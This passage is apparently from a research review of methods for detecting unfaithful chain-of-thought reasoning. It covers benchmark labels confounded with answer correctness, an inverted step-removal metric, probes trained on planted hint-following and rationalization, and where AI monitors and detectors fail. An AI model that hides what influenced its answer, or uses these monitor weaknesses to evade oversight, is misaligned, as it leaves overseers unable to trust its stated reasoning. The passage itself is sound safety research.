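The judge that assessed each chain as a whole usually did best. Its F1 ranged from 65% to 79% on chains from the two open models and from 42% to 71% on chains from the other two. Adding mistakes had an F1 of 15% to 67% and did best on algebra, where each step tends to depend on the one before.

### What the annotators could see

*FaithCoT-Bench* acknowledges that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning, and it uses the visible signs as a substitute. One of its examples shows that these signs can be unreliable. The question asks what "coma" originally stood for. The model writes that the word comes from the Greek for "deep sleep", concludes that it never stood for anything, and picks the correct option. The experts labelled this chain unfaithful because it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation. The reversal is hard to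 find in the text, and nothing there shows how the model reached its answer.

The experts agreed with each other, with a Cohen's κ between 0.81 and 0.97, although this was after they had discussed the cases and dropped the unresolved ones. Their agreement is evidence of reliability but not of validity. Some of the signs may also indicate incomplete rather than false reasoning, since a model that seems to skip a step may have carried it out without writing it down.

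The opposite error, labeling an unfaithful chain faithful, is more serious. If a model settles on an answer early and then writes a careful derivation that considers every option, the chain shows none of the eight signs, and the experts would probably call it faithful. Their labels can therefore identify unfaithfulness in ordinary text when it leaves visible signs, but they also depend on how plausible the chain looks, which Jacovi and Goldberg warned against.

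AI judges have an advantage on this benchmark that has little to do with faithfulness. Their prompt describes the same two groups of signs and offers the same three labels (faithful, unfaithful and uncertain) as the experts' instructions. A judge that follows the prompt applies nearly the same rules as the experts to the same text, so it should agree with them more often than a metric that measures something else.

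### Most of the unfaithful chains had wrong answers

Angdembay and colleagues analysed the benchmark's public release and found that the labels were closely tied to correctness:

| Answer | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 281 | 233 | 45% |
| Correct | 682 | 107 | 14% |

Of the 340 unfaithful chains, 233 (69%) have wrong answers. Labeling every chain with a wrong answer unfaithful therefore identifies 69% of the unfaithful chains, and it also correctly labels 71% of the faithful ones. For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of those two rates, or about 0.70. On the 633 chains for which every metric was available, the rule's AUROC was 0.696. The rule requires the correct answers, so it is useful as a baseline but not as a detector.

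The size of this effect depends on the version of the data. In the benchmark paper's counts, which come from an earlier version, 52% of unfaithful chains have wrong answers. The same calculation on those counts gives the baseline an AUROC of only about 0.64.

Bentham and colleagues had already found that a faithfulness score for whole models could largely reflect accuracy. To see whether the same was true of individual chains, Angdembay and colleagues tested the metrics separately on wrong and correct answers. Within each group, correctness is constant and can't help a metric. These are the AUROCs, with each signal used in its intended direction:

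| Signal | All chains | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step removal | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.333 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.547 | 0.622 |
| AI judge | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.830 |

(The judge's figures are for all 1,303 labelled chains. On the 633 used for the other rows, it scored 0.771, 0.635 and 0.832.)

On wrong answers, none of the metrics was detectably better than guessing, though the uncertainty leaves room for modest effects. On correct answers, the number of unsupported steps mostly measured length, the problem that the six invented chains in the first section illustrated. Its apparent usefulness disappears when it is compared with the total number of steps. The share of steps that lacked support, which doesn't grow with length, scored only 0.528 on the full set of correct answers.

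The judge was the only signal that clearly beat the correctness baseline, but it did much worse on wrong answers, where it scored 0.679. That score partly reflects differences between the four models, since the judge scored between 0.60 and 0.66 within any one model. A monitor that relied on this judge would therefore be weakest on wrong answers, where most of the labelled unfaithfulness was.

The experts may have been able to tell which answers were wrong, and this may have influenced their labels. Angdembay and colleagues raise this possibility and respond that the difference between wrong and correct answers remains when they use the benchmark's separate yes-or-no label for unfaithfulness. But that label is also a human judgement of the same text, so it doesn't remove the concern.

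They also found an error in the benchmark's documentation. The release gives each chain one of four codes, which show whether its answer is right and whether it is faithful, and the documentation had swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. They compared the codes with the stored answers, and 785 of the 789 chains whose codes meant "correct" once the swap was undone had correct answers. They could also reproduce the accuracy figures in the benchmark paper, but only with the swap undone. The maintainers corrected the documentation in July 2026.

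The labels were unaffected, but anyone who relied on the documentation would have swapped the two groups and concluded that metrics work on wrong answers and fail on correct ones.

### Why step removal pointed the wrong way

Step removal is supposed to give faithful chains higher scores, but its AUROC of 0.349 means that unfaithful chains usually scored higher. The average scores show where this came from:

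| Chains | Average step-removal score |
| --- | --- |
| Correct answer, labelled faithful | 0.230 |
| Wrong answer, labelled faithful | 0.371 |
| Wrong answer, labelled unfaithful | 0.397 |
| Correct answer, labelled unfaithful | 0.405 |

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so deleting the step changes little. A model rationalizing an answer it couldn't have reached by itself can't do this. Step removal therefore gives the sound derivation a low score and the rationalization a high one. The pens example fits this account, since its chain is a good solution but scored only 0.02.

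The researchers found the same inversion on chains where a hint had apparently changed the answer. Without using human labels, they measured an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. However, the faithful chains all came from problems the model had solved without a hint, and the unfaithful ones from problems it had first got wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the faithful chains were therefore bound to be easier to reconstruct. The result supports their explanation of how step removal behaves, but it is weaker evidence that the metric generally rates unfaithful chains as more faithful.

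Step removal measures dependence on the text, while the experts judged how the text reads, so the inversion also doesn't show that the experts were right and the metric wrong. The practical conclusion is only that a developer shouldn't use step-removal scores as the ground truth for training or ranking other detectors, because those detectors would learn to disagree with careful human readers.

### Testing whether planted cases resemble natural ones

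Angdembay and colleagues also tested directly whether planted cases resemble natural ones. They created two kinds of artificial unfaithfulness, trained probes to detect each kind from a model's activations, and applied those probes to the human-labelled chains. If planted and natural cases produce similar activations, a probe trained on planted cases should also detect natural ones.

To produce instructed rationalizations, the researchers gave a model the correct answer to a mathematics problem and asked for clear, convincing reasoning that led to it. For comparison, they had the same model solve problems on its own and kept only the correct solutions, so both kinds of chain ended in the right answer.

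To find answers that changed because of a hint, they took problems the model had got wrong and asked them again with a remark such as "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure", where B was correct. They kept the chain of thought if the model switched to the right answer without mentioning the remark. The comparison chains came from problems the model had solved without a hint.

They left the instructions and hints out of the text they fed to the probes, which worked well on chains of the kind they had trained on. On new instructed chains, the AUROC was 0.74 for Llama and 0.81 for Qwen, and on new hint-induced chains it was 0.75 and 0.84. On the human labels, averaged over all the models' layers, the results were much weaker:

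| Probe trained on | Human-labelled test chains | Llama | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructed rationalizations | Wrong answers | 0.431 | – |
| Instructed rationalizations | Correct answers | 0.557 | 0.517 |
| Hint-induced changes | Wrong answers | 0.616 | 0.484 |
| Hint-induced changes | Correct answers | 0.555 | 0.425 |

Only the 0.616 was statistically significant (p = 0.017, or 0.034 after correction for testing two models). A probe given only the questions scored 0.413 on the same test, so problem difficulty probably doesn't explain the result. When the researchers took the hint-induced chains from logic questions instead, the Llama probe no longer transferred, while Qwen's reached 0.553 (p = 0.046, not corrected for the several tests they ran).

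The probe's transfer from hint-induced chains, which all have correct answers, to chains with wrong answers is puzzling. Perhaps in both cases the written reasoning did not lead the model to its answer. That is true of the hint-induced chains if the hint caused the model to switch answers, but it is only a guess about the others. The hint labels are also noisy, since Llama solved 59% of the supposedly hint-dependent problems when asked again without a hint. On the 47 of 185 chains whose problems it failed twice more, the probe's transfer score was similar, at 0.596, but the sample was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.078).

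### What this means for validation by instruction

Instructing a model is an easy way to produce unfaithful text, and several tests of faithfulness metrics depend on it. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues gave their post-hoc organism the answer in its prompt and asked for supporting reasoning, which is very close to the instructed rationalizations here. Liu, Zhang and Lei told models to keep a hint secret. The transfer results suggest that such text may be recognizably different from other unfaithful text, because the model is following an instruction.

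In Llama, probes trained on instructed chains also transferred to hint-induced chains, and vice versa, with average AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.63. The strongest difference between faithful and unfaithful chains pointed in a similar direction in the two planted sets, but in a weakly opposite direction in the human-labelled wrong answers. A metric that works on two kinds of planted case may therefore be detecting something that planted cases share but natural ones lack.

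The evidence against training on instructed cases is still limited. These cases all end in correct answers, so their closest natural counterparts are unfaithful chains with correct answers. The human-labeled data include only 26 such chains for Llama and 48 for Qwen. On that comparison, probes trained on the two kinds of data did about equally well in Llama (0.557 and 0.555). The clear advantage of training on hinted cases comes from one model's wrong answers. Since the experts tend to label plausible chains as faithful, a probe could also fail this test because it detects a kind of unfaithfulness that they missed.

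Probes learn whatever separates their training data, whereas a metric like early answering has a fixed formula. For a fixed metric, the equivalent check is to compare its results on planted and natural chains. Angdembay and colleagues provide one such comparison. They found that step removal was inverted on both the hint-induced chains and the human labels, so testing it on the hints first would have predicted its failure on the human labels. This is limited evidence that results on planted cases carry over, although easy problems supplied many of the faithful chains in both sets.

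Detectors also normally lose some performance when they move to new data. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness detectors on 14,996 chains and found that AUROC fell by at least 0.15 when they changed the setting. Detectors that were moved from one model to another in the same family scored 0.58 to 0.66, so Llama's 0.616 is not unusually low.

Mohammad and colleagues found that changes of setting made a detector's verdicts inconsistent only 5% of the time for one existing detector and 7% for their own, compared with the more than 25% they had predicted. Over 80% of the inconsistency came from random variation between runs. Combining four runs of a detector worked nearly as well as the more elaborate detector they designed. In a transfer test based on a single run, noise could therefore look like a difference between planted and natural reasoning.

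### A detector that compares the text with the model's internals

Human labels can also serve as training data, which raises a further problem. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, trained a detector on the benchmark's labels. It uses circuit tracing, which approximates a model with simpler parts and estimates how much each part contributed to a prediction. The detector works in four steps:

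1. In each sentence, select a few tokens that the model was uncertain about and that change what follows if replaced.
2. Trace the internal features behind the model's predictions at those tokens, and compress them into a list of numbers.
3. Represent the written sentence by averaging the model's activations over its tokens.
4. Link the sentences into two graphs, one for the traced features and one for the written text, and measure the distance s between them.

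A large distance is meant to show that the text doesn't match the computation. But the detector learns which differences count. For each chain, training minimizes

- s, if the experts called the chain faithful
- max(0, m − s), if they called it unfaithful, where m is a fixed margin

Training shrinks the distance for chains the experts approved of and increases it for the others, so the distance is not an independent measurement of faithfulness. If the experts' labels depend on whether the answer is correct, the detector can learn to recognize signs of a wrong answer, and Shen and colleagues don't report results separately for correct and wrong answers. Both graphs are also computed from activations, which may just reflect the words in the text, as in the security study by Li and colleagues.

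They report better results than every other method they compared. However, their only AI judge has the same F1 scores as the benchmark's weaker judge, which looks for errors in individual steps. They leave out the stronger one, which assesses the whole chain. These are the F1 scores on Llama's chains:

| Questions | Circuit-based detector | Step-by-step judge | Whole-chain judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
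| Logic | 60.8 | 59.4 | 77.7 |
| Misconceptions | 71.5 | 67.3 | 69.7 |
| Algebra | 72.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| Biomedicine | 79.7 | 69.2 | 79.2 |

(Another table in the paper appears to swap the algebra and biomedicine results.)

The circuit-based detector does much worse than the whole-chain judge on logic, slightly better on misconceptions and algebra, and about as well on biomedicine. The comparison is rough because the detector needed some of the labelled chains for training. The detector also transferred poorly to and from algebra, with most F1 scores less than half those of a detector trained on the target questions.

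Internal evidence may still add information that a reader can't get from the text. On Llama's wrong answers, the judge used by Angdembay and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.599 and a simple probe had 0.656. The two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated, and averaging them gave an AUROC of 0.699. Applying the circuit-based detector to hint-induced chains, or to two model organisms that differ only in what they disclose, would show whether it detects more than the experts' preferences.

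### Labels that don't depend on a reader

In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks for testing methods that analyse chains of thought. They tried each method on data similar to its training data and on a different kind of data. To avoid relying on human judgement, they labelled cases by running the same model many times. For example, one task is to predict whether a model is about to stop reasoning. They generated 50 continuations from the same point and kept the case only if at least 45 had the same outcome. Anyone can repeat this procedure and get roughly the same labels.

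Two of the tasks come close to testing faithfulness. In one, the user gives an opinion on a moral dilemma from Reddit. In the other, the prompt says that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. The researchers ran each question 50 times with the remark and 50 times without it to measure how much the remark changed the answers. A method then had to classify a single chain of thought by whether the model had followed the remark or reached the answer independently.

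In the professor task, the hint always pointed to the correct answer. When Ivanova and colleagues had earlier allowed wrong hints, AI monitors reached AUROCs above 0.96, often by checking whether the answer was right. With correct hints, following the professor and solving the problem lead to the same answer, so monitors can't distinguish them by checking correctness. With human labels, researchers can't control correctness in this way and can only separate the wrong answers from the right ones afterwards.

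They scored each method by multiplying the share of influenced chains it caught by the share of independent chains it cleared. Guessing gives 0.25 and perfection gives 1. These are some results for the professor task, where the new data consisted of questions about everyday physical tasks:

| Method | Similar questions | New kind of question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI monitor without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
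| Word-frequency classifier | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Probe using the whole chain's activations | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Testing only on similar questions would have favored the monitor over the probe, and testing only on the new ones would have reversed that choice. In the user-opinion task, the best methods scored above 0.8 on moral dilemmas, but monitors and probes fell to about chance on questions about whether a comment was sarcastic. Part of that drop came from decision thresholds that no longer suited the data, since the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold, fell less.

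The user-opinion task also has a confound, because models were more likely to follow the user's opinion when unsure of the answer. A baseline that measured only how undecided the model was during its reasoning had an AUROC of 0.83 on the sarcasm questions. A method could therefore score well by detecting uncertainty, just as a metric could score well on the human-labelled chains by detecting wrong answers.

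These labels are also less certain for a single chain than for a question. As in other hint tests, some of the answers that match the hint would have been the same without it, and nobody can tell which ones. Ivanova and colleagues adjust their detection rates for this, but the label on an individual explanation may still be wrong.

A larger limitation is that the labels record only whether the planted cue influenced the answer. A chain that states the influence, such as "the professor is probably right, so B", gets the same label as one that omits it. To test faithfulness with these tasks, a researcher would also have to check whether the chain mentions the cue, and people disagree about what counts as a mention.

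Another of the nine tasks is closer to measuring post-hoc reasoning. The researchers interrupted the model after each sentence, made it answer, and recorded how undecided it was. Methods had to estimate its indecision from the chain so far. The best one, a probe, explained 42% of the variation on similar questions, but on new datasets it typically did worse than always guessing the average. It may have tracked confidence correctly but on the wrong scale.

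### When the labels disagree

A planted cause with a good manipulation check is better evidence than a human label for deciding whether a metric measures faithfulness, because it can show that a well-written chain is misleading when a reader couldn't tell from the text. Repeated sampling gives similarly independent evidence about what influences a model, even when nobody has planted a cause. Arcuschin and colleagues found a natural bias this way using paired river questions, although their evidence came from many answers and didn't establish what happened in any one chain.

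Human labels are most useful for finding unfaithfulness that no experimenter thought to plant, such as an unexplained reversal in the middle of a proof. They are a poor final standard because, when a metric does well on planted cases and badly on human labels, the planted cases may be unrealistic, or the experts may have labeled unfaithful chains as faithful.

One experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could mix chains influenced by a hint they don't mention with independent chains of similar length and difficulty, all with correct answers, and ask annotators who don't know about the hints to judge whether each chain is faithful. If the annotators called 80% of both groups faithful, their labels would be useless for detecting this kind of influence, and a metric's disagreement with them would be weak evidence against the metric. If they called 80% of the independent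 chains faithful but only 30% of the influenced ones, human labels would deserve more weight. Angdembay and colleagues plan to release 898 hint-induced chains, which could supply much of the material.
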